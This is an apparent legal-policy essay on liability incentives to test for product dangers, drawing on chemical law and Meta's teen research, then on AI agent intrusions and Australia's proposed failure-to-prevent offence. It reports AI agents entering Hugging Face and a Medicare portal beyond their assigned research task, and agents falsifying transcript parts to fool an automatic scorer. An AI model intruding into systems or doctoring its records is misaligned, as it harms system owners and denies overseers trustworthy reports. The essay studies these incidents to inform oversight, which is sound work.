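A developer that chooses its own tests may have a legal reason to choose easy ones, because a victim's lawyers can use the results against it. Chemical companies faced this problem long before AI developers did. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), the law professor Wendy Wagner argued that American courts had made it cheaper for manufacturers not to know whether their products caused cancer.

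### Chemicals that nobody tested

Suppose a woman develops cancer twenty years after working with a solvent, and sues its manufacturer. She has to show that the solvent can cause her kind of cancer, which takes experiments on animals or studies of exposed workers. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research, but if it has done none, she will probably lose, and if it has found a danger, its report will be her best evidence. Good test results don't reliably protect the manufacturer, because courts may still hold it liable for a danger that thorough testing missed. Wagner concluded that "it is only rational for manufacturers to choose ignorance".

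In principle, American courts treat a failure to test as careless. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge of its product and must test it. But carelessness matters only if the woman can prove that the solvent made her ill, and for that she needs the tests the manufacturer never ran.

Wagner does not blame manufacturers for everything they don't know. To show with 95% confidence that a chemical gives cancer to fewer than one animal in a million, a laboratory would have to feed it to three million animals and compare them with another three million. Tests of AI models face the same statistical limit. Other gaps are preventable with ordinary tests. In 1984 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, listed 33 useful laboratory tests for toxicity, of which one or two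 were enough for a first screening. The Council also estimated how many substances had no toxicity data at all.

| Type of substance | Share with no toxicity data |
|---|---|
| Drugs and their inactive ingredients | 25% |
| Pesticides and their inactive ingredients | 38% |
| Food additives | 46% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 56% |
| Other chemicals, at least a million pounds made a year | 78% |
| Other chemicals, less than a million pounds | 76% |
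| Other chemicals, quantity unknown | 82% |

Drugs and pesticides, which generally need testing and official approval before sale, had the fewest gaps. Among the other chemicals, manufacturers had tested the ones they made in bulk no more often than the rest, although the bulk chemicals probably reached more people. If fear of lawsuits encouraged testing, one would expect manufacturers to have tested those chemicals more often.

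These figures do not prove that liability law caused the ignorance, because companies had other reasons not to test. By 1996 it cost $2–4 million to test one chemical for cancer. Customers tended to assume that products were safe, and competitors could use the results for free. The managers who saved the money would often have changed jobs before anyone fell ill. Ignorance is also not always deliberate. Wagner cites a study of nine companies by George Eads and Peter Reuter, who observed that when several departments design a product, officials may wrongly assume that somebody else has tested it. She says only that the law is partly responsible, which seems right.

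Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act requires a company to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk. In 2005 DuPont agreed to a $16.5 million settlement over claims that it had withheld information about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, including evidence from 1981 that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby. A company that had never tested its workers' blood would have had no such evidence to report. Section 8(e) therefore makes it riskier for companies to hide evidence of danger, but it also gives them another reason not to look for it. Most of the new AI reporting laws have this weakness too.

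### The cost of looking

Steven Shavell made the general argument in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). Under strict liability, a company has a reason to find out about a danger, because it will pay for the harm whether or not it knew. If it is liable only for dangers it knew about, it has no such reason unless courts treat the failure to investigate as a fault in itself.

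Suppose a developer can spend $1 million to search its agents' logs for a dangerous habit, which has a one-in-ten chance of existing. If the habit exists, it will cause $100 million of harm to strangers unless the developer spends $20 million on a fix. These are the developer's average costs under different rules, in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Looking | Not looking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 3 | 10 |
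| Knowledge-based liability | 3 | 0 |
| Knowledge-based liability, but failing to investigate is a fault | 3 | 10 |
| Strict liability, victims trace three harms in ten | 3 | 3 |
| Strict liability, victims trace one harm in five | 3 | 2 |

Looking costs the developer 1, plus a one-in-ten chance of spending another 20, for an average of 3. If it doesn't look, there is a one-in-ten chance of 100 in harm to strangers, an average of 10. Strict liability makes the developer pay for that harm, so it is better off looking. Under knowledge-based liability, it pays nothing if it stays ignorant, so it saves an average of 3 by not looking while strangers bear the average loss of 10.

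A court can correct this by asking what the developer should have looked for. Spending 3 to avoid 10 is plainly reasonable, so a developer that did not search is at fault and pays the 10. But the court would have to estimate the cost of a search and its chance of finding anything, and would depend on the developer for most of the evidence.

Strict liability needs no such estimate, but it works only if victims can find out who harmed them. If they trace only one harm in five to the developer, ignorance costs the developer 2, which is less than the cost of looking. The two costs are equal when victims trace three harms in ten. In theory, courts could make up for the four untraced harms by multiplying the damages for the fifth by five.

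Strict liability can also fail if courts punish a company more severely for knowing about a danger. Suppose the fix removes only 80 of the 100 in harm. A developer that looks spends 1 on looking and has a one-in-ten chance of paying 20 for the fix and 20 in damages. Looking therefore costs 5 on average, still much less than the average of 10 for not looking. But if juries award four times the loss against a company that knew of a danger and carried on, the 20 in damages becomes 80. Looking then costs 11 on average, so the developer is better off not looking.

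Tracing harm to its source is a serious problem with AI agents. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had broken in until OpenAI told it, and two of the first three organisations that Claude models entered had noticed nothing. When a chatbot harms a depressed user, the harm is more like that from a chemical, since the illness could have many causes. But the evidence about an agent is often in the developer's logs, and searching them may take days, while an animal study takes years. Much of what developers don't know about their agents' past behaviour is therefore preventable ignorance in Wagner's sense.

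### Meta's research on teenagers

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is a well-documented example of a technology company reconsidering research into its own products. On 14 September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal Meta findings, leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, about Instagram and teenage girls' mental health. The next day, according to *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg emailed senior colleagues that recent events had made him consider "whether we should change our approach to research and analytics around social issues".

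He thought Apple had avoided such criticism. 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* quotes him as saying that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff" and that this had "worked surprisingly well for them". He also complained that Meta attracted more criticism because it reported more child abuse material. The emails became public through New Mexico's lawsuit against the company. Particle.news' *Unsealed Emails Show Zuckerberg Considered Scaling Back Meta’s Social-Issue Research* reports that Meta's managers then discussed centralising access to sensitive studies, outsourcing them or disbanding some teams, and favoured centralising access. Meta says it remains committed to research.

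The emails are limited evidence about liability because Zuckerberg was reacting to bad publicity rather than a lawsuit. Apple is also a poor comparison because, as 9to5Mac points out, it does not run a social network.

The advice of Meta's lawyers is more direct evidence. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia described four internal Meta documents in her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. They date from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta was already facing lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. In two, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove parts of their research showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use that material. A third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research into mental health harms. The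 fourth concerned a presentation for executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Meta did not dispute that the communications were genuine.

A client's conversations with its lawyers are normally confidential, but not if the client wanted help with a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. Williams found probable cause that Meta had sought and followed advice to obscure its liability, and ordered it to hand over the documents. Probable cause is a low standard, and she said she was not deciding whether any misconduct occurred. Meta told Bloomberg Law (*Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*, 2025) that the conversations were "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and that nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings.

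Other judges have not settled the matter. In January 2026 a federal judge in California refused to apply the same exception to certain Meta documents about its research on young users, as Field reported in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (2026). The appeals court in Washington let Williams' order stand in July, but only because it found no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group that had supported Meta. Whether the advice was improper matters a great deal to Meta but less to Wagner's argument, because the problem goes well beyond one company if lawyers routinely give advice like this.

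Lawyers for 29 states made similar accusations at a trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026, saying that Meta had covered up research showing that Instagram was addictive for teenagers (Kerr, 2026, *Meta accused of covering up research on teen social media addiction*). A former engineering director told jurors that the company took a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to children under 13 (AP, 2026). The states also accused Meta of collecting these children's data without their parents' consent. The federal children's privacy law covers services aimed at children, and other services only if they have "actual knowledge" that a user is under 13. This second rule is a clear example of knowledge-based liability, and a company that never asks users' ages is less likely to have the knowledge that would make the law apply.

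Meta settled the claims of 47 states before the jury gave a verdict. On 26 August it agreed to pay $17 billion, about 8% of its 2025 revenue, limit how long children can use its apps and introduce other protections, as Ortutay reported in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The states had accused Meta of misleading the public about its findings. Another company might conclude that it should never study such harms, so that it has no research to conceal, but the states could hardly have made the same accusation against a company that published its research and acted on it.

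Three weeks later Zuckerberg said that competition and liability give AI companies enough reason to act on safety individually, according to CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026). On Shavell's analysis, he is right about liability only if victims can usually trace the harm and liability does not depend on what the company knew.

### What AI developers have done so far

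Cohen and colleagues note that Anthropic searched its own test records only after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic already had the transcripts, but apparently nobody had thought to check them for intrusions. That supports the claim that companies can easily stay unaware of harm they have caused. But Anthropic then published what it found. A company that cared only about its legal costs would probably have kept quiet, or never looked.

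Anthropic may have cared more about its reputation, or worried that someone else would reveal the intrusions. It also faced little risk under American hacking law, because discovering a past accident does not make it intentional.

OpenAI also looked harder than it had to when it invited METR and Redwood Research to examine its agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free use of its models. OpenAI decided which dates and questions they would cover, and could remove any non-public information except the basic terms of the work. The scope excluded OpenAI's own handling of the incident. The researchers say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where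 they noted it.

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues admit they knew their report might "incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after serious incidents. They say this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. The footnote shows that investigators who rely on invitations have to consider whether they will be invited again, which could make a report milder even if everything in it is true. It isn't evidence that any company has refused an investigation.

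Studying a risk can also help a company in court, if Cohen and colleagues are right that a documented risk analysis can defeat a charge of recklessness. The apparent conflict with Wagner depends on how well known the danger is. After July 2026, a laboratory that tests hacking agents can hardly claim never to have heard of one escaping. A prosecutor could prove without the laboratory's files that it knew of the risk, so a record of sensible precautions can only help it. If only the laboratory could have discovered the danger, its analysis may be the one document that proves it knew. The law therefore encourages companies to study dangers that everyone already knows about, and may discourage them from searching for new ones.

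### Comparing the remedies

Under knowledge-based liability, the developer in the example faces a cost of 3 if it looks and none if it doesn't. A remedy can make ignorance more expensive, make looking cheaper or safer, or take the decision away from the developer.

| Remedy | Looking | Not looking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to test, with a fine of 50 and a one-in-ten chance of getting caught | 3 | 5 | The developer looks |
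| Courts presume that a developer without records knew of the danger | 3 | 10 | It looks, if victims can trace the harm |
| Protection for companies that report incidents | 3 | 0 | It doesn't look |
| Exception for behaviour found in evaluations | 3 | 0 | It doesn't look |
| Independent tester with a right of access, at public expense | 2 | 2 | The tester looks, and the developer pays for any fix |
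| Permission to run tests that would otherwise be illegal | 3 | 0 | It may look, but has no financial reason to |

The Research Council's figures are good evidence that **duties to test** work, because companies had tested drugs and pesticides much more than other chemicals. They also show the limits of these duties, since a quarter of even the drug ingredients had no data, and the Council judged a third of the tests it examined on unregulated chemicals to be inadequate. A duty also needs a regulator that can impose it before anyone knows of a danger. Until Congress changed the law in 2016, the EPA often needed test results to justify requiring the tests, because it generally had to show first that a chemical might be dangerous or that companies produced a great deal of it.

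The EU's AI Act avoids that problem by requiring developers of the most capable models to evaluate them whether or not anyone suspects a danger. But a legislature can specify tests only for dangers that somebody has thought of. For other dangers, it could require developers to search their records regularly for unauthorised access, which does not depend on predicting how an agent might get in.

The law could presume against companies that lack records. The EU's new product rules do a version of this by presuming a defect when a company fails to disclose relevant evidence. This is fair because the company, not the victim, decides what to record. It also helps victims trace harm to its source, provided they already suspect the right company. But a developer could satisfy a record-keeping rule by storing logs that nobody reads. Anthropic had kept its transcripts and still did not know what was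 in them. A better presumption would apply to a company that did not make a reasonable search.

Records can also be false. METR and Redwood found that OpenAI's agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, in an attempt to fool the automatic scorer. A court should be wary of treating an agent's transcript as complete, especially if the agent could alter it.

Wagner later went further, arguing in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022) that liability rules should make companies rigorously investigate what they have deliberately avoided knowing. She builds on Alexandra Lahav's "knowledge remedy", under which a court can make a defendant pay for research into the harm its product may do. Lahav's remedy might suit AI better than chemicals, since a judge could order a search of existing logs instead of waiting for a long medical study. Someone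 would still have to suspect the harm and sue before a court could order the research.

**Reporting protection.** Aviation has the best-known example. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after a misunderstanding about its clearance to approach the airport. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a clearance in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of such mistakes and removed the names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though the aviation authority may still record the violation. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

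AI developers could use such a system. A Claude model's intrusion in January 2026 might have served as a warning to OpenAI if Anthropic had found and shared it at the time. But a developer has to search for its agents' mistakes, whereas pilots already know about the ones they report. Pilots also have a personal interest in avoiding the next crash, while the victims of an agent's mistakes are usually strangers to its developer.

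The EPA's experience suggests that protection from penalties is better at bringing out existing knowledge than at creating more. In 1991 the agency offered to limit penalties for companies that searched their files for studies they should have reported under section 8(e). Companies sent in more than 10,000 documents. They had already done those studies, and the offer gave them no reason to start new ones.

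It is difficult to decide how much protection a company should get for reporting. If a report exempts the company from compensating its victims, they bear the loss. A narrower protection would remove only the extra punishment for having known. In the example with quadruple damages, that would cut the cost of looking from 11 to 5 while the victims still received full compensation. The developer would then look if it were strictly liable for the harm, but not under knowledge-based liability, because it would still owe nothing if it didn't look.

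A law can make an exception for behaviour found in evaluations. California's SB 53, for example, does not count deception as an incident if the developer's own test was designed to elicit it. Without an exception like this, the laboratory with the most thorough tests would report the most incidents and look the most dangerous. The exception should not cover harm outside the test, since both the Hugging Face break-in and the UK AI Security Institute's incident began as evaluations. The exception also keeps useful information from the regulator. The law could require developers to keep the results and report totals, without treating each result as an incident.

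**Independent testers.** METR and Redwood learned a great deal in six days, but OpenAI could have declined to invite them. A public body with a right of access would not depend on the company's goodwill, and a developer could not keep itself ignorant if the tester had to report to both the company and a regulator. The government would have to pay for the work, or charge all developers a fee that did not depend on the findings. Testers can also miss things, and if courts gave developers full immunity after a clean report, developers would have less reason to keep looking after the testers left.

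Sometimes a safety test can itself be a crime. In the United Kingdom it is illegal to make an indecent image of a child, even with AI, so a developer that asked its model for one to test its safeguards could commit the offence it was trying to prevent. In November 2025 the British government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection groups, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to run these tests under strict conditions.

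This exemption is sensible because it protects approved testers from prosecution and keeps the ban in place for everyone else. It helps developers that already want to test. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the proposal but said that testing should not be optional.

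## The Medicare portal incident: Australia's proposed failure-to-prevent offence

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI searched its agents' records and found that one agent had entered an Australian government website about three weeks before the break-in. OpenAI had asked this agent to research medical spending, not to take a hacking test. The Australian government is now considering a failure-to-prevent offence, which would make it a crime for a company not to take reasonable steps to stop a specified harm. A prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone intended the harm.

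### From the intrusion to the email

The intrusion happened on 18 June 2026 in the United States, early on 19 June in Canberra. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, says that the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website where researchers look up totals from the national health insurance scheme.

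Without an account or password, the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of the program's internal files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, personal information or passwords.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give agencies a detailed account.

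The government was slow too. The email went to an inbox for public tip-offs. Staff read it the following afternoon, but the Prime Minister's office did not hear about it until nine days after it arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the intrusion on 24 September. Four days later, OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for both the intrusion and the company's response.

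### Why the existing offences fitted badly

The main Australian offence that might have applied was unauthorised access to restricted data, which also came up in the gym case. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie called AI agents "a poor fit for offences of this kind". The prosecutor has to show that a person or company, rather than the agent, had the required intention. Hattie thought this would be very difficult when the agent did something its operator neither directed nor foresaw, a gap that also exists in American hacking law.

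The Criminal Code offers a possible way round it. A person "causes" unauthorised access if their conduct substantially contributes to it, which could describe the employee who started the agent. The Code also attributes an intention to a company whose culture tolerated the offence or led to it, even if no director knew. But prosecutors have seldom relied on this rule. To use it here, they would have had to prove that OpenAI had such a culture by June, before most of the known incidents. OpenAI could also argue that its culture had not tolerated or led to an offence, because no person had meant to enter the portal.

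Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, wanted a prosecution, but none followed. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a Guardian report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the incident. Reporters asked Albanese whether the company had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it is still unclear whether the intrusion broke any Australian law.

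The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* concludes from the incident that a hostile act may no longer reflect a human decision. If Russian or Chinese software had entered the portal, Australians would have assumed somebody had ordered it.

### What the rapid review recommended

The government commissioned a rapid review in September, and on 10 November it published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all. The full text, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, finds that the government's procedures worked well for malicious hacking but did not suit an incident like this one. Officials were unsure whether it was anything new, so nobody considered the wider implications early on. The reviewers expect more such incidents because advanced AI will probably continue to behave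 in ways that are hard to predict, monitor and control. They say even the developers do not yet know the full extent of the risks.

Recommendation 3 is that the government consider making it compulsory to report AI safety incidents, including "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", within a time limit. ABC News describes misaligned behaviour as conflicting with the developer's intentions, which is close to unintended behaviour in general. The recommendation is wider than California's reporting law because it does not mention harm. It would also cover the portal incident more clearly than Australia's data breach rules, which concern personal information.

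The recommendation sets no deadline. Under New York's 72-hour limit, OpenAI would have had to report by about 15 August, nearly four weeks earlier than it did. But its security team did not record the intrusion until 55 of the 84 days had passed, and a duty to report what a company knows would not have shortened that delay.

Recommendation 4 suggests protecting developers and others who disclose incidents and near misses. The protection could be "analogous to existing Limited Use protections" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). The reviewers probably meant schemes like the one in Australia's *Cyber Security Act 2024*, under which information that an "impacted entity" volunteers about a cyber incident is generally not admissible against it. Investigators can still obtain the same facts in other ways.

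That scheme was designed for victims. A hacked hospital that asks the government for help should not have to worry that its call will become evidence of poor security. In the portal case, the impacted entity was Services Australia, and OpenAI was responsible for the agent that broke in. There is still a reason to protect OpenAI's report, because Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion and might never have. But that protection would benefit the company the proposed offence is meant to punish.

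Recommendations 3 and 4 also conflict to some extent. The 2024 Act protects information that a company gives voluntarily, so it would not protect a compulsory report. Australian companies, unlike individuals, have no privilege against self-incrimination, so prosecutors could use the report unless the new law prevented it. A sensible compromise would make the report inadmissible but leave the underlying logs available to the police.

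Recommendation 8 asks the Attorney-General's Department and other agencies to consider two criminal law reforms, which the government could combine. These are criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" and the failure-to-prevent offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the proposed wording of the offence, under which the company that developed a model would be responsible for the model's "harmful conduct" if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

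Accepting these recommendations commits the government to very little, since they mostly ask it to consider or explore something. Nobody has published a draft of the offence. The government has promised more definitely to create a regulator, under legislation that it plans to introduce in 2027. Developers of frontier models would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
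- identify and manage serious risks
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- publish safety and security frameworks
- adapt as the standards change.

Australia's AI Safety Institute would evaluate the models. The regulator could impose "significant penalties", but the government had not said how large when it announced the plan.

### The British offences behind the idea

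The best-known failure-to-prevent offence is in section 7 of the United Kingdom's Bribery Act 2010. Before then, prosecutors could usually convict a company of bribery only if somebody very senior had taken part. In large companies, the people paying bribes were often junior employees or consultants abroad, and directors had an incentive not to ask what the consultants did with their fees.

Suppose a British engineering company hires a consultant overseas, and he pays a minister £50,000 for a contract. Under section 7, the prosecutor has to prove that the consultant committed bribery, that he was performing services for the company, and that he meant to win business or a business advantage for it. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that a director knew. The company's only defence is to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery. This is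 an easier standard than the one the prosecutor has to meet.

The UK Parliament used the same structure for helping others to evade tax in 2017, and for fraud in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. The fraud offence took effect in September 2025 and applies only to large organisations. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024, so its lawyers are already familiar with this type of law.

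| | UK bribery offence | UK fraud offence | Australian proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the underlying act? | A person performing services for the company | An employee, agent, subsidiary or other person performing services for it | A model that the company developed |
| What is the underlying act? | Bribery | One of a list of fraud offences | "Harmful conduct", so far undefined |
| Who is meant to benefit? | The company | The company or its clients | Not stated |
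| What can the company plead? | Adequate procedures | Reasonable procedures, or that it was reasonable to have none | Reasonable steps |
| Who has to prove it? | The company | The company | Undecided |

The British offences therefore don't require the company to have a guilty mind, but they still require someone to have one. The consultant must commit bribery, with the intention that bribery requires, even if nobody prosecutes him. If Australia copied section 7 and replaced "person" with "AI model", no company could be guilty, because an AI model cannot commit a crime and there would be no underlying offence.

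### Harmful conduct without a criminal

Parliament would therefore have to define the harmful conduct without relying on anyone's guilt. It could use the human-conduct test, as the Illinois and Rhode Island bills did. It could keep the physical part of existing crimes, such as unauthorised access to data, and ignore the state of mind. Or it could set a threshold of injury or damage.

These definitions lead to different results in the portal case and in an innocent one, where an administrator mistakenly gives an agent the wrong login and the agent uses it to open a restricted file.

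| Definition of harmful conduct | The portal intrusion | The wrong login |
|---|---|---|
| A crime if a person had done it | Probably, if the agent's records suggest it "knew" it had no permission | No |
| The physical part of a listed crime | Yes | Arguably |
| Serious injury or damage | No | No |

The physical definition seems the most practical. The court would not have to determine what an agent knew, and the definition covers the portal incident even though nobody was hurt. It may include trivial events like the wrong login, but a company would usually have a good defence in those cases because it had taken reasonable care. A damage threshold would suit an offence with very heavy penalties, but it would exclude the incident that prompted the proposal.

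Britain has not settled this question either. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in AI regulation, beginning with the need to define harms and acceptable risks.

The Australian wording also links the company to the act differently from British law. A British company is liable only for people who work for it, and only when they intend to benefit it or its clients. That excludes an employee who takes bribes for himself. It is hard to say whom the portal agent meant to benefit, if anyone. Under the Australian wording, the link is that the company developed the model. This is simple to apply in the portal case, because OpenAI built and ran the agent.

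Liability is less simple when someone other than the developer runs the model. The gym agent reportedly used an Anthropic model, but Andrew ran it through OpenClaw. Under the proposed wording, only Anthropic could be guilty. A developer can bar its model from cancelling a stranger's booking, but it cannot see how every customer has set up an agent, and it has almost no control over a model whose weights anyone can download. Parliament could extend the offence to whoever deploys the model and expect different preventive steps from developers and deployers.

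### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Parliament would be very unlikely to apply a new crime to past conduct, so OpenAI is probably safe from the proposed offence. This section assumes, hypothetically, that the offence was already in force on 18 June, as worded in recommendation 8. When reporters asked Albanese whether the incident would have breached the proposed laws, he did not answer that directly either.

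The prosecutor could easily prove that OpenAI had developed the model. The company said so in its email.

It would be harder to prove that the conduct was harmful. The agent took data that was not public at the time but has since become public, and Albanese called the direct implications minor. If the offence used a physical definition based on the existing access offence, OpenAI might also dispute that the data was restricted, which in Australian law means protected by an access control system, because the agent had not needed a password. The prosecutor would reply that the page existed to supply reports, not to let visitors run commands on the server. The prosecutor's argument seems better, but the offence should include its own definition of unauthorised access to avoid this dispute.

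Most of the trial would be about whether OpenAI took reasonable steps. The Australian wording makes failure to take them part of the offence, so the prosecutor would probably have to prove that failure beyond reasonable doubt. Under the British model, OpenAI would have to prove that it did take them. The difference matters because most of the evidence is in OpenAI's files in California. If the jury could not decide whether OpenAI's monitoring had been good enough, the company would be acquitted under the Australian wording and convicted under the British one. Parliament should probably follow Britain, since the company knows what it did and why.

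The words "that harm" might also cause problems. OpenAI would say it could not have taken steps against an agent that hacks a statistics portal while researching medical spending, because nobody had imagined one. This is the argument about levels of foreseeability again. A court could avoid it by asking about steps to prevent unauthorised access in general, but the statute would be clearer if it said "harm of that kind".

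Even on that reading, the case is weaker than it would be for July. By 18 June Australia's cyber-security agency had published its warning about agents, and a team inside OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet when they were not supposed to. But nobody at the company had yet dealt with the Hugging Face break-in, and the ExploitGym results concerned models that had been told to hack. Michael Duffy of Monash University welcomed the government's proposals but expected problems in "working out if harms were foreseeable and proving fault" (*Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*, Dynamic Business).

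### Reasonable steps before there is a standard

Walsh thinks prevention can be as simple as disconnecting the agent's computer from the internet. That is good advice for a hacking test, but an agent that researches medical spending needs to read websites, as OpenAI's lawyers would argue at trial.

Less drastic precautions were available. OpenAI could have let the agent read ordinary pages while blocking requests that tried to run commands on someone's server, or given it stored copies of the websites. It could have asked why a research task needed a model without the usual safeguards, although OpenAI might answer that models still in training do not have them yet. It could have had a monitor stop the agent after the failed attempt on the Institute of Health and Welfare, which was the best warning available that morning. A jury would need expert evidence about whether such measures were usual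 in June 2026 and whether they worked.

The late email would not be part of the case, because notifying Services Australia in August could not have prevented an intrusion in June. The delay angered ministers, but only a reporting duty can deal with it.

Britain reduced the uncertainty by publishing guidance before its offences took effect. The bribery guidance sets out six principles: proportionate procedures, commitment from senior managers, risk assessment, due diligence, communication and monitoring. They are quite general, and juries still have to apply them. In *R v Skansen Interiors* (2018), a new chief executive discovered that his refurbishment company had paid bribes to win contracts, and the company reported itself to the police. It argued that a company of about 30 people did not need elaborate procedures, but the jury convicted it.

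In *Skansen*, the company was prosecuted despite its candour, which is relevant to any AI developer considering whether to report an incident. Without the reporting protection in recommendation 4, a failure-to-prevent offence could discourage the disclosures that recommendation 3 is meant to produce.

Bribery guidance also drew on decades of experience. Accountants know what a suspicious payment looks like, and a company checking its consultants in 2026 can use much the same methods as in 2016. Precautions for AI agents may be out of date within months. Australia could start with the safety frameworks that developers already publish, but a company that promised little would then be held to a low standard.

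Workplace safety law offers a better starting point. Australian employers must do what is "reasonably practicable", which depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, what the employer knows *or ought to know* about the danger, and which precautions are available. Cost is considered only after these, and excuses an employer only if it is grossly out of proportion to the risk. A test like this can adapt without a new statute each time. It also doesn't reward a developer for ignorance, provided that courts decide developers ought to monitor their own agents. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke seems to want the same result, as he said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

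The planned regulator could then publish guidance and update it, and the offence could take effect some months after the guidance is first published. Complying with the guidance should count in a company's favour but not guarantee an acquittal. If it did, a developer that discovered a new danger could ignore it until the regulator added it to the guidance.

### Criminal or civil, with fault or without

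The Sydney lawyer Avinash Singh says in Taylor (2026), *Humans or robots?*, that no current offence covers harm that AI causes "without human intent or negligence", and that the failure-to-prevent offence is meant to fill this gap. The offence would fill only part of the gap. A company that fails to take reasonable steps has been careless in much the same way as a negligent one, and a company that took every reasonable step would be acquitted however much harm its model did. Singh also doubts whether criminal law can hold companies to account for behaviour that may be unpredictable. The offence answers that doubt fairly well, because it punishes companies for failing to take precautions rather than for the unpredictable behaviour itself.

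Walsh wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, because the companies are so rich that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". Under the British model, the section 7 offence does not make directors personally guilty. The penalty is an unlimited fine, since a company cannot go to prison. Australia would need a separate offence for executives, which would presumably require proof that they had been reckless.

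Ed Santow, a professor at the University of Technology Sydney, expects civil penalties to be "much more useful". A regulator can prove a civil case on the balance of probabilities and act sooner. He compares this with workplace safety, where he says unreasonable conduct brings a civil penalty and reckless disregard can bring criminal charges. This distinction is sensible, but Australian workplace law is harsher than he describes, because it makes most breaches of an employer's safety duties criminal offences, including lesser offences that require no proof of recklessness.

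Those lesser breaches are strict liability offences, and Parliament could create similar ones for AI instead of a failure-to-prevent offence. In the simplest version, a company would commit a crime whenever its model gained unauthorised access to a computer. The prosecutor would not have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable steps, so the lack of a settled industry standard would not matter. The company could not escape liability by hiring experts to say that its monitoring was normal for the time. It would also know exactly which result it had to avoid.

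The objection to such a rule is that it would convict careful developers as well as careless ones. OpenAI would have been just as guilty if it had used every known precaution, so the public could infer much less about the company from its conviction. Judges could take its care into account in sentencing, but a developer that expects a conviction either way has less reason to report what it finds. The government's drafting guide also recommends only modest fines for strict liability offences, normally up to 300 penalty units for a company. That is roughly A$100,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. Parliament can depart from the guide, as it did for foreign bribery, but there it gave companies the defence of adequate procedures.

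Strict liability might not avoid the argument about precautions. Section 10.1 of the Criminal Code provides a defence if the forbidden event resulted from a "non-human act or event" that was beyond the defendant's control and that the defendant could not reasonably have been expected to guard against. The drafters were presumably thinking of storms and animals, but an AI developer would certainly try to use the defence, so a new statute should specify whether an AI agent's act counts as a non-human act. If it does, the court will have to decide what precautions the developer could reasonably have been expected to take, much as it would in a trial for failure to prevent.

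Strict liability works better for breaches of specific safety rules, which is close to the other option in recommendation 8. For example, Parliament could make it an offence to run a model without safeguards on an open internet connection, or to miss the deadline for reporting an intrusion. The company would be guilty because of its own conduct, so the law would not have to define harmful conduct by a machine. The offence would not depend on harm, and an inspector could discover a breach before an agent had attacked anyone. But somebody has to think of the rule first, and before June 2026 a regulator would probably have written one that covered hacking tests but not an agent researching medical spending.
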